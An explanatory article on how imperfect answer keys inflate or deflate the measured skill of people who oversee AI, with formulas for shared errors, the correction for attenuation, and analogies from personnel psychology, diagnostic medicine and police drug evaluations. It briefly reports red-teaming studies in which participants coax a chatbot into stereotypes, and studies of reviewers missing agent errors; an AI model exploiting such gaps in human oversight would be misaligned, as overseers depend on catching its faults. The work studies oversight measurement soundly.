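# How weak answer keys can inflate the measured skill of people who oversee AI

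## What overseers do and what they are scored against

People who oversee AI judge or test how AI systems behave, so that someone can correct or stop a system when it goes wrong. To measure how good an overseer is at this, researchers and employers compare the person's judgments with a standard, which psychologists call a criterion. For much of what AI systems produce, the truth isn't readily available, so researchers instead use a panel's opinion, a majority vote, a rulebook or another AI model's verdict. A high score then means that the person agrees with the substitute, which shows skill only to the extent that the substitute is right.

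### Raters, red-teamers and reviewers

"Overseer" covers several jobs. One is the rater, who reads what an AI system has written and records a judgment of it. If someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, the rater might see two replies side by side and mark the better one.

A red-teamer tries to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults, for example by coaxing a chatbot into repeating an ethnic stereotype and rewording the request each time it fails. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty participants made 82 such attempts, most of them in 45-minute sessions. Of these, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The group's success rate was 63% if the ambiguous cases count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

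A reviewer checks the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to add discount codes to an online shop, then read the changed files before the changes reach customers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work. The developers set limits for the agent in advance and drew up plans with it, but they talked most about reviewing the finished product. They seldom watched the agent while it ran.

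These jobs all involve detecting errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, describes error detection as one of the main ways oversight can work. A person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override the system.

Knowing who oversees AI well matters for both regulation and hiring. The European Union's AI Act requires that people keep meaningful control over high-risk AI, as Dhanorkar and colleagues note, and a person who cannot see an AI's errors has little control over it. Projects that hire raters already select them by test score. *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI tutors, had candidates label ten items and generally required at least eight labels to match the existing ones. About 73% of the crowd workers passed.

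Whether training or experience helps matters just as much, because many overseers have little of either. More than half of the red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) had done the work for less than a year. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found participants ranging from lay people to licensed professionals. If experience improves detection, exercises that rely on novices will miss faults, and if it does not, there is less reason to pay for professionals. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, proposes taking people out of routine checking. An independent agent would review agent-written code, and a person would step in only when an agent's confidence is low or a change passes a set level of risk. The argument is that people cannot keep up with the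 code agents write and end up approving whatever looks correct. How far that is true depends on how many errors reviewers catch, and measuring that requires deciding what to score them against.

### Why nobody may know the right answer

The ground truth is the fact that an answer key is meant to record, such as whether a reply is dangerous or a program has a bug. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if researchers had the ground truth for every item, they would not need people to label the items. They add that the ground truth may be unknown or contested, and that some items may have no single true answer.

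Harm is the clearest case, because what counts as harmful depends partly on norms. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health, using the same rubric. Their agreement, measured as an intraclass correlation (1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the factor rated. The usual minimum is 0.40. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where a firm answer is most wanted. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of good practice, but the accounts were incompatible. One put safety first, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. The study shows that certification and a shared rubric do not guarantee a common answer, though three raters are too few to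 show how common such disagreements are among psychiatrists.

Some of the red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed never told participants what would count as a harmful response, while others supplied long lists of categories with criteria for each. The same chatbot reply could therefore count as a success in one exercise but not in another.

Sometimes the facts needed to score an overseer arrive late. Jafari and colleagues stress that the consequences of a mental-health conversation unfold over months and years, long after the rating is done. Research has a similar lag, because scientists learn whether a finding holds up when others try to repeat it or build on it. Anyone scoring reviewers of research today therefore has to rely on opinion. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists graded human and AI reviews of 82 papers from the Nature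 family of journals. Their grades show what specialists think of a review now, but not whether its criticisms will turn out to be right.

Some work is also too long or too hard to check. Whether a program handles a refund correctly has a definite answer, but finding it may take more hours than a study can pay for. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed complained about the volume of agent-written code, the difficulty of understanding code they had not written, and having to reread all of it after every correction. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who checked an agent's log of its steps missed small errors with large effects. The users' standards of correctness were also subjective and changed as they worked.

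In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide to reading the records that AI systems leave behind, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise direct measurement or one careful grader where a true value exists, and several graders where the matter is subjective. Their advice is about checking automated judges, but it also applies to checking people. The harder case is work whose true value exists but is impractical to establish, because people can easily mistake a panel's verdict for fact.

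### From planted flaws to self-ratings

The strongest criteria do not depend on anyone's opinion of the finished item. One example is a planted flaw, a fault that researchers put into the material on purpose and therefore know is there. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people program with a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a planted defect that the visible checks did not catch, and recorded whether each participant fixed it. Planted flaws are less realistic, however, because they include only the flaws that researchers thought of.

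Answers that a machine can check come close to this standard, provided that the check is independent of the work. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written entirely by an AI agent. The code that stored some data and the code that read it back used the same wrong formula, so the two errors cancelled out. A test that stores data and reads it back with such code shows only that the program is consistent with itself. A passed test is therefore a proxy criterion, a measurable stand-in for the ground truth, although some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated it as a guarantee.

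Later outcomes, such as whether the software failed in use, don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they take time to appear and reflect more than the overseer's judgment. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, reports the same complaint about production records and sales figures, which vary with working conditions the worker can't control.

The next type of answer key comes from a panel of experts who work independently of the person under test. Researchers often call expert labels "gold", but they can be less reliable than the name suggests. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labeled by two screened experts and two crowd workers. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the items.

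A majority vote, which Harvey and colleagues call a "silver label", needs several people per item but no experts. Like a panel's joint verdict, it is a consensus criterion, meaning an answer key made from the agreement of several judges. How well it works varies with the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, an independent expert labelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and matched the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. In Jha's data, even on the 2,885 items where both experts agreed with each other and both crowd workers did too, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A rater who matched every expert label on those items would score 100% against the experts' key but only 76.4% against the crowd's.

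Model judges are cheaper still, since one model can grade thousands of items overnight. All three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so a key written by such a model may favor the crowd's answers even though nobody chose that. Red-teaming research relies heavily on such inherited standards. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that they often took their definition of a successful attack from an earlier dataset, a classifier or a judge's prompt without saying so.

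Self-ratings are the weakest standard for scoring overseers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, when participants failed to fix a hidden defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

This ranking is rough. A good model judge may well be more accurate than tired crowd workers on factual items, and a panel of two people who disagree half the time is not a strong criterion. The order mostly reflects how independent each criterion is of fallible judgment, including that of the overseer being tested.

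### The criterion problem

Personnel psychologists faced the same problem decades before chatbots existed. To show that a hiring test picks good workers, they had to compare test scores with some measure of good work, or criterion, and the available ones (training grades, supervisors' ratings, output) all had faults. Gottfredson calls this the "criterion problem". Psychologists can check a test against a criterion, but they usually have no further standard for checking the criterion itself. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike named the ideal the "ultimate criterion", meaning the complete final goal of selection or training. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) treats it as an abstraction that real measures only approximate.

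Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, complained that psychologists had given little systematic attention to how they built their criteria, and set out to classify the ways a criterion can go wrong. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists four faults adapted from their work: deficiency, contamination, unequal scale units and the wrong weighting of parts. A red-team score weights its parts wrongly if it counts a mild insult and a recipe for poison as one success each. Textbooks teach relevance alongside these faults. Brown, in *Evaluating Criterion*, defines it as the degree to which the criterion in use relates to the ultimate criterion.

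The three terms that matter most for AI oversight are easy to see in the studies above.

- **Relevance.** The ultimate criterion for a code reviewer is roughly that bad code does not get through. Fixing a planted defect bears directly on that. Busy typing does not: in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed the hidden defects typed no faster than people who missed them, so a score for visible activity would have had little relevance.
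- **Deficiency.** The criterion leaves out something that it should measure. A safety rating for a single mental-health reply omits whatever happens to the user over the following months.
- **Contamination.** Something irrelevant gets into the criterion. For *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI assistant. A researcher settled the official scores after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's commentary. An expert who simply copied the AI could therefore gain marks for it. The researchers also compared the results with a key free of AI influence, averaged from the experts' own first ratings.

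Some textbooks use "contamination" more narrowly. In McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* it means that the criterion is based, in whole or in part, on the measure it is supposed to check. SIOP's example is a supervisor who learns that an employee did brilliantly on a test and then rates the employee's work more highly. The broader sense covers this and any other irrelevant influence on the criterion. The National Research Council, citing Brogden and Taylor, warns that contamination does the most damage when the irrelevant factor is correlated with what is being tested. Random quirks in marking make it harder to compare people, but a quirk that favours those who think like the panel will make them look more skilled.

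### Agreement, correctness and improvement

Interpreting any study of overseers requires distinguishing reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. When several judges label the same items, their agreement is evidence only of reliability. Suppose a panel's instructions treat any reply with a medical disclaimer as safe. The judges will all pass a reply that gives a fatal dose and ends with "consult your doctor". Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on label quality, warn against inferring validity from agreement, because people can misread a concept in the same way or follow the same ambiguous instruction.

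Some projects train their raters to agree. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), twenty raters of AI-made lessons first discussed borderline cases together, and those who then agreed too little with the group received extra feedback. This is a sensible way to get consistent ratings, but the final agreement is only weak evidence that the group was right, because the project had corrected raters who disagreed with the group.

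The other distinction is between a level of skill and a gain in skill, and Dissanayake and colleagues report both. Beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. These levels come from different people, so they cannot show that practice made anyone better, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link to success. The gain is the same group's rise from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions fared. Because the experiment used planted defects, this is a rise in defects fixed. There was no comparison group without feedback, so the cause could be the feedback or practice with the set-up.

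An overseer's true accuracy is the share of items on which they match the ground truth, and their apparent accuracy is the share on which they match the answer key. Studies report apparent accuracy, which readers tend to take for true accuracy, but a flawed key can push the score either way. People who train with feedback from the key may learn to see faults better, or they may learn what whoever wrote the key believes. If the key is a panel's opinion, a rise in scores could therefore reflect closer agreement with the panel rather than better oversight.

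## When a flawed answer key lowers measured skill and when it raises it

When the answer key is wrong on an item, an overseer loses a mark for answering correctly and gains one for making the same mistake. Which effect is larger depends on two numbers. The key error rate, e, is the share of items on which the key is wrong. The shared-error rate, s, is the share of those items on which the overseer gives the same wrong answer.

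### Two-option items

If an overseer marks 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe and the key is wrong about 15 of them (e = 15%), any gap between the overseer's true and apparent accuracy comes from those 15. On the other 85, the key matches the ground truth, so scoring against either gives the same result.

Because there are only two possible answers and the key is wrong on those 15 replies, an overseer earns a mark on them only by making the same mistake as the key. An overseer who does so on 9 of the 15 (s = 60%) gets 9 marks instead of the 6 a correct key would have given, so the score is 3 points too high.

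The general case works the same way. On the items that the key gets wrong, the overseer earns e × s from the key but would earn e × (1 − s) from the truth. The difference is:

apparent accuracy − true accuracy = e × s − e × (1 − s) = e(2s − 1)

The bracket is positive only when s is above one half, so a flawed key inflates a score only if the overseer shares more than half of its errors. The bracket also lies between −1 and 1, so the score is never off by more than e. If the key is 95% right, an overseer's score can be at most 5 points too high or too low.

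The table applies the formula to an overseer with a true accuracy of 70% and a key that is 85% right.

| Share of the key's errors that the overseer also makes (s) | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 55% |
| 30% | 70% | 64% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 100% | 70% | 85% |

### When the errors are independent

The 64% in the table assumes that the overseer's errors are independent of the key's, so an overseer who is wrong on 30% of all items is also wrong on 30% of the items the key gets wrong. The overseer and the key are both right on 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of items and both wrong on 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%, which adds up to 64%.

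Such a key also shrinks measured improvement. If training lifts the overseer's true accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score rises only from 64% to 71%, because each real point of gain adds 1 − 2e points to the score, here 0.7. To detect this gain, a study would need more than twice as many test items as it would with a perfect key. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork made a similar calculation for classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). They calculated how many items with unreliable labels are worth one perfectly labelled item, assuming independent errors and a known rate of mislabelling.

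Medical researchers meet the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an established one, the reference standard, that also makes mistakes. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classification that was right 80% of the time and scored it against a reference that was wrong 10% of the time. When the classification's errors were independent of the reference's, the classification scored 74%, as the formula predicts.

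When faults are rare, overall accuracy can hide a much larger distortion in the measured catch rate. Foody's numbers would mean 100 harmful replies in every 1,000 from a chatbot. A key that is 90% right labels 90 of those 100 as harmful, but it also mislabels 90 of the 900 harmless replies. Half of the 180 replies it labels harmful are therefore fine. An overseer who is right 80% of the time flags 72 of the 90 truly harmful replies in that group and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The overseer therefore appears to catch 90 of 180 harmful replies, or 50%, when the real rate is 80%.

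If errors are independent and researchers know how often the key is wrong, they can calculate true accuracy from the score. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, did this for EEG recordings of emergency patients. Specialists first read each recording with full access to the patient's records, and colleagues later reread it without them. The first reading served as the reference for the second. If the first reading was perfect, the second correctly cleared 64% of normal recordings, after a correction for inconsistency between readers. If the first reading caught only 90% of abnormal recordings and cleared 98% of normal ones, the estimate for the second rose to 81%. But both readings came from the same recording and the same team, so a confusing trace could have misled both readers. If so, adjusting for errors in the first reading overstates the second reading's accuracy.

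AI researchers use similar corrections. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct an automated judge's measured error rates for mistakes in the human labels. It explicitly assumes that the judge's errors and the label errors are independent given the true answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead assumes that a model matches the key equally often whether the key is right or wrong. With a key that is 85% right, a score of 64% is corrected to 70% under the usual assumption of independent errors, but to 60% under the other assumption. The score alone is not enough to tell which assumption holds.

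### When the overseer makes the key's mistakes

At the other extreme, the overseer makes all of the key's mistakes. Someone with a true accuracy of 70% then scores 85%. A colleague with a true accuracy of 80%, whose errors are independent of the key's, scores 71%, so an employer who hired by score would pick the worse overseer.

A perfect overseer would also score 85%, by agreeing with the key only where it is right. With this key, a score of 85% is therefore compatible with any true accuracy from 70% to 100%. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower limits on a classifier's true error when its errors are not independent of the key's. Narrowing the range further requires an estimate of how many errors the overseer shares with the key. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels produced by people and AI models, treats a correct label and a shared bias as two possible explanations of agreement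 and updates their probabilities as new judgments arrive.

Scores higher than the key's own accuracy are less ambiguous, because nobody can reach them without agreeing with some of the key's errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when someone speaking Tamil on the telephone has finished their turn, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct and treats measured accuracy much above that as a sign of agreement with labelling mistakes. Its best model scored 86.13%, well below that level, but a score in that range does not rule out shared errors.

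In Foody's simulation, a classification that repeated all of the reference's errors appeared to score 90% when its true score was 80%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, was distorted far more. When one case in ten was truly positive, precision appeared to be 65% but was really 31%. Foody also tested a classification no better than tossing a coin against a reference that was wrong 30% of the time. If the classification shares all of those errors, the formula gives it a score of 80%. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular measure on which coin-tossing should score 0, rose as high as 0.65.

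A flawed key inflates an overseer's score only if the overseer makes more than half of the key's errors. An overseer who is right 70% of the time would make 30% of them by chance. If the real figure is 45%, the errors are positively related, but the score is still too low. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) shows that positively related errors can make a medical test look either better or worse than it is, although some researchers had supposed they would always make it look better. In one example, the test and the reference each detect 80% of real cases and clear 80% of healthy people, and their errors are moderately related. The test's measured detection rate is then too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common.

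The effect also depends on the kind of mistake in the key. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes blood culture, the usual reference test for typhoid, as never wrong when positive but finding only about half of real infections. The paper considers a hypothetical new test that detects 80% of infections and clears 90% of uninfected people, used in a group where 20% have typhoid. Scored against blood culture, the new test appears to detect 80% of infections if the two tests' errors are independent, and 100% if it finds every infection that blood culture finds. With independent errors, its false-alarm rate appears to be 18% instead of the true 10%, because infections that only the new test detects count as false alarms. Similarly, when a code reviewer is scored against a list of known bugs, any real bug they find that is missing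 from the list counts against them.

On disputed items, scoring by agreement also rewards whoever sides with the majority. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a test of whether a language model can stand in for a human rater. The model passes if swapping its label for one of the human labels does not lower the panel's agreement by more than a small margin. In simulations where the raters formed two camps of unequal size, a model that followed the larger camp could pass even when its labels were somewhat noisier than the humans'. That result is reasonable when the panel's shared judgment is the target, as Omar and colleagues intend, but the test would be a poor way to find out whether the larger camp is right.

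### More than two options

When there are more than two options, an overseer can be wrong without agreeing with a wrong key. Suppose the overseer has to say which of four kinds of fault a reply contains. On an item that the key gets wrong, the overseer may give the right answer, the key's wrong answer, or some other wrong answer. The last of these earns nothing from the key or from the truth, so it drops out of the comparison. If c is the share of the key's errors on which the overseer is correct, the formula becomes:

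apparent accuracy − true accuracy = e(s − c)

With two options, c is 1 − s, which gives the earlier formula. With more than two options, scores can be inflated even when s is below one half. If e is 15%, an overseer who repeats 40% of the key's errors, answers 30% of those items correctly and gives a different wrong answer on the rest is overrated by 1.5 percentage points. The inflation still cannot exceed e.

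Agreement by luck is also rarer with four options. If our overseer with 70% true accuracy spreads wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, independently of the key, the chance of repeating any given key error is 10%. The overseer then scores 61%, compared with 64% for two options, but a true gain of 10 points raises the score by 8 points instead of 7.

In practice, wrong answers tend to cluster on the most tempting option. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on labels from a language model, compared its answer key with an independent labeller's answers to the same questions. The two disagreed on 33 multiple-choice questions. On 18 of these (55%), the labeller chose the option that the study had paired with the key's answer as easy to confuse with it. Choosing evenly among the wrong options would have given 27%. The sample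 is small, but even the low end of the margin of error (38% to 70%) is above 27%. This clustering brings the multi-option case closer to the two-option one.

### Rising scores and falling accuracy

To see what the key does to a measured gain, apply the two-option formula before and after training and subtract. As long as the key error rate stays the same:

apparent gain = true gain + 2e × (change in s)

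Suppose again that the key is wrong on 15 items out of 100. Before training, the overseer is right on 70% of the 85 items where the key is right and repeats 30% of the key's errors. After training, the overseer is still right on 70% of those 85 items but repeats 80% of the key's errors.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the key where it is right | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Matches with the key where it is wrong | 4.5 | 12 |
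| Apparent accuracy | 64% | 71.5% |
| Correct answers where the key is wrong | 10.5 | 3 |
| True accuracy | 70% | 62.5% |

The overseer's score has risen by 7.5 points even though their actual performance has fallen by 7.5 points. The formula accounts for the full 15-point difference (2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.15), and adding it to the actual change gives the measured one (−7.5 + 15 = 7.5). In the reverse case, a trainee who stops repeating the key's mistakes improves by 7.5 points but appears to decline by 7.5 points.

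A flawed key inflates a score only when s exceeds one half, but it inflates a measured gain whenever s rises. If training raises s from 10% to 40%, the scores before and after training both understate the overseer's accuracy, yet the improvement between them is overstated by 9 points. A researcher with good reason to think that the key understates people's skill can therefore still report too much progress.

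*The Achilles Heel of AI*, a paper on training data for high-stakes systems, describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers put the same artificial errors into the training and test labels. The models still seemed to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. A model that learned such labels perfectly would score 100% with a true accuracy of 75%. People may not absorb a key's errors as thoroughly as a model does, so the experiment shows that shared errors can inflate scores, but not by how much in human training.

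### Ratings on a scale

Many overseers give a number instead of a verdict, for example when they rate how harmful a reply is from 0 to 10. Researchers then usually report a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Write J for the overseer's judgments, C for the criterion and T for the truth. The observed correlation between overseer and criterion is:

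r(J,C) = r(J,T) × r(C,T) + partial r × √(1 − r(J,T)²) × √(1 − r(C,T)²)

The first product is the agreement that arises because both sets of ratings follow the truth, and the rest is agreement from other sources. The partial correlation measures how closely the overseer's ratings still track the criterion when the truth is held constant, and the square roots reflect how much of each set of ratings the truth doesn't explain. If the overseer and the panel both rate replies with swear words as more harmful than they are, the partial correlation will be positive.

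Suppose the overseer's ratings correlate .40 with the truth and the panel's correlate .70. With no shared error, the observed correlation between the two sets of ratings is .40 × .70 = .28, below the overseer's true .40. If their ratings have a partial correlation of .40 after controlling for the truth, shared error adds .40 × .917 × .714 = .26, and the observed correlation rises to .54. The observed correlation overstates the overseer's skill once the partial correlation passes about .18.

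### The correction for attenuation

Personnel psychologists' standard remedy for the first of these problems, the drop from .40 to .28, is the correction for attenuation, which divides an observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability. For ratings by a single supervisor, they usually use a reliability of .52, the average correlation between two supervisors' ratings of overall job performance in Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt's *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996). The square root of .52 is .72, so the correction multiplies every correlation by 1.39.

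In this example, when errors are independent, dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability raises it from .28 to .39, almost exactly the true figure of .40. When errors are shared, the same correction raises the correlation from .54, which is already .14 too high, to .75, which is .35 too high. A different reliability would not solve this, because reliability cannot exceed 1 and dividing by its square root never lowers an inflated correlation.

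Psychologists have argued about the correction for other reasons. In *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014) objected to using such a low reliability at all. Earlier research had found that hiring tests could explain at most about 16% of the differences in job performance, but in newer studies the figure for a single test was 16% to 36%. LeBreton and colleagues attributed much of the increase to laxer standards for the reliabilities used in corrections. When they corrected several tests this way and combined them, the share of the differences explained seemed implausibly large.

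Shen, Cucina and colleagues, in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, defended the .52 figure. Other estimates ranged from .45 to .60, and they knew of no evidence that contradicted it. They argued that an employer wants to predict what supervisors in general would say about a worker and has little interest in one supervisor's quirks. Without the correction, even a perfect predictor of performance could correlate only .72 with a supervisor's ratings, which makes good tests look mediocre. As for explaining too much, the contributions of hiring tests do not simply add up, because the tests overlap with one another and with other causes of good performance.

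*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found a higher average reliability of .65, with .57 for managers and .68 for other workers. It advises against using one overall figure. A reliability of .65 makes the correction smaller, but the correction still raises the inflated .54 to .67.

An older dispute is about what it means when supervisors' ratings disagree. Murphy and DeShon (2000) argued in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* that supervisors differ in systematic ways, so their differences should not be treated as random error. The correlation between two supervisors' ratings can therefore be higher or lower than the true reliability. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) replied in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* that this argument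 confuses reliability with validity and, if taken seriously, would leave psychology with no usable model of measurement.

The effect on an overseer's measured skill depends mainly on whether the overseer shares the criterion's errors. If one supervisor has a quirk that the overseer doesn't share, it lowers the correlation much as random noise does, and the correction can reasonably make up for that. A bias that all the supervisors share is worse, because it makes the criterion look more reliable and, if the overseer has it too, makes the overseer look more skilled. Shen and colleagues state the assumption that measurement error is random and so cannot correlate with the predictor, which would rule this out.

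The same assumption lies behind their argument that the correction is harmless for choosing between tests because it multiplies every correlation by the same amount. The correction does preserve the ranking, but shared errors can make the ranking wrong before the correction is applied. Compare the overseer above with a better one, whose ratings correlate .60 with the truth and who shares none of the panel's errors. The better overseer's observed correlation is .60 × .70 = .42, against .54 for the worse one. After correction the figures are .58 and .75, so the worse overseer still ranks higher, and by a wider margin.

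## Answer keys influenced by the person being tested

An overseer who helped make an answer key can share its errors. If the overseer's own vote counts towards the majority, or the person who settles the key has already read the overseer's opinion, some of the overseer's mistakes enter the key and are then marked correct. This is the most direct form of criterion contamination, and it can happen without anyone meaning to cheat.

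### Voting on your own answers

Suppose three raters mark chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, and researchers score each rater against an answer key made from the majority verdicts. If all three raters decide by coin toss, any two of them will disagree on half of the replies. The third rater's vote then decides the majority, so it always matches the key. On the other half, the first two form the majority, and the third agrees with them half the time. A rater with no skill therefore scores 50% + 25% = 75% on average.

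With five raters, the other four split evenly in 6 of the 16 equally likely combinations of votes, or 37.5% of the time. The coin-tosser matches the key on all of those replies and on half of the remaining 62.5%, or about 69% in total. The advantage shrinks slowly as the panel grows. In a panel of eleven guessers, each still agrees with the majority 62% of the time.

Competent raters also score higher when their own votes help set the answer key, though the effect is less extreme than for a panel of guessers. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, their majority is right 90% of the time, and each rater agrees with it 84% of the time. Each would agree only 74% of the time with the majority of three other, equally accurate raters, so including a rater's own vote adds about 10 points to their score. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring each rater against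 only the other raters' votes.

### A key written with the AI's comments at hand

The study of *EduPanel*, the AI judge of teaching videos, had both versions of this problem. The researcher who settled the official scores had read both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' average error against those scores was 0.87 points in their first ratings and 0.73 after they had seen the AI's assessments and could revise their own. Some of that 0.14-point improvement may only reflect the AI swaying the experts and the researcher in the same direction.

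To check this, the team recalculated the gain with four keys built only from the experts' first ratings. The gain was 0.10 when the key was the average rating, with or without the highest and lowest scores, 0.08 when it was the median, and 0.05 when it was the most common rating. The experts still improved under every key, but the gain was 29% to 64% smaller than the original.

The choice of key mattered even more for the AI's own score. The version whose comments the experts saw ran on Google's Gemini model. Its average error was 0.55 against the official scores but 0.85 against the trimmed average, which leaves out each item's highest and lowest rating. A version that ran on a GPT model had an average error of 1.00 against the official scores and 0.87 against the trimmed average. The two versions were about equally close to the experts, but Gemini scored far better on the official key.

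Some of Gemini's lead may be deserved, because a comment that persuades a researcher can also be correct. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All twelve experts accepted the explanation, but the AI caught the mistake. If the key were built from the experts' first ratings, their error would count as the right answer, and anyone who later accepted the AI's correction would lose marks. On 16 items, the official score had moved away from the experts' view and towards the AI's, and the team treated this count as the most the AI could have added. The official score still differed from the AI's on 47% of items, so the researcher was not simply copying the AI.

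The AI-free keys were also contaminated, because they included each expert's own first ratings. In a plain average of twelve, this makes an expert's error look one-twelfth smaller than it would against the average of the other eleven. Against the trimmed average, the typical expert's error was 0.87 and the AI's was 0.85, so the team concluded that the AI was about as reliable as a typical expert. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the comparison slightly favoured the experts, because only they had helped to form the key. The same overlap probably makes the AI-free estimates of the gain a little too low, because experts' revised ratings were compared with a key that still contained their old ones.

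Nobody re-rated the videos without the AI, so the remaining gain could also come from taking a second look. A test with planted errors depended much less on the key. The researchers altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were usable after screening. When an altered score was compared with a correct one, the experts had agreed less with the altered score 77% to 78% of the time across all five keys.

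### When the test is part of the diagnosis

Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias when the result of the test under study forms part of the reference diagnosis. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of a study that measured how well X-rays and CT scans reveal a faulty shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the same images. A misleading image could lead to an unnecessary operation, which would count as proof that the image was right. Pavlou and colleagues consider the choice of standard reasonable because no independent one existed, but it may have made the imaging look more accurate than it was.

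Even occasional copying noticeably raises an overseer's score. As calculated earlier, an overseer who is right 70% of the time scores 64% against an independent key that is 85% right. If the author of the key adopts the overseer's answer on one item in five, chosen at random, the overseer matches the key on all of those items and on 64% of the rest. The overseer's score rises to 71%, even though the key's accuracy falls from 85% to 82%. If the author adopts half of the overseer's answers, the score rises to 82% and the key's accuracy falls to 77.5%.

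Knowing the first result can also influence people who mean to judge for themselves. A doctor who has heard that an ultrasound was positive may look harder for signs of disease on the next scan. Pavlou and colleagues call this diagnostic review bias. Someone who decides whether a red-teamer's attack succeeded is in a similar position if the red-teamer's report opens with a claim of success.

Hiding the overseer's answer from whoever sets the key prevents this kind of influence, but it does not help when both rely on the same poor evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) draw this distinction in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. They found no sign that an AI's output had entered the labels in any of the studies. But in 33 of them, the labels came from a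 person who had read the same image as the AI, so both would miss any inflammation the image did not show.

### Police officers who identify drugged drivers

Drug recognition experts are police officers trained to judge whether a driver is impaired by drugs and, if so, by what kind. They question and physically examine the driver, and sometimes carry out a search. American prosecutors use their opinions in court, and the usual evidence that these opinions are accurate is three studies from the 1980s and later. In a laboratory study by Bigelow, 98.7% of the people whom officers judged intoxicated had received a drug. In a field study by Compton, officers who said a driver had taken drugs were right 94% of the time. In an Arizona study by Adler, laboratory tests supported 83.5% of the officers' decisions.

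In *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, Kane (2013) assessed the three studies against a standard checklist for research on diagnostic tests and concluded that none of their figures measures how accurately officers identify impaired drivers.

The main problem is circular reasoning. A driver fails a roadside sobriety test, which officers treat as proof of impairment. A breath test then finds too little alcohol to explain the failure, so an officer examines the driver and names a type of drug. If a laboratory later finds that drug, the officer appears to have been right about the impairment too, although the result shows only that the drug was in the driver's body. The evidence of impairment is still the sobriety test, which is part of the procedure the studies were supposed to check. None of the studies measured driving or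 impairment in any other way, and none allowed for sober people who fail the test.

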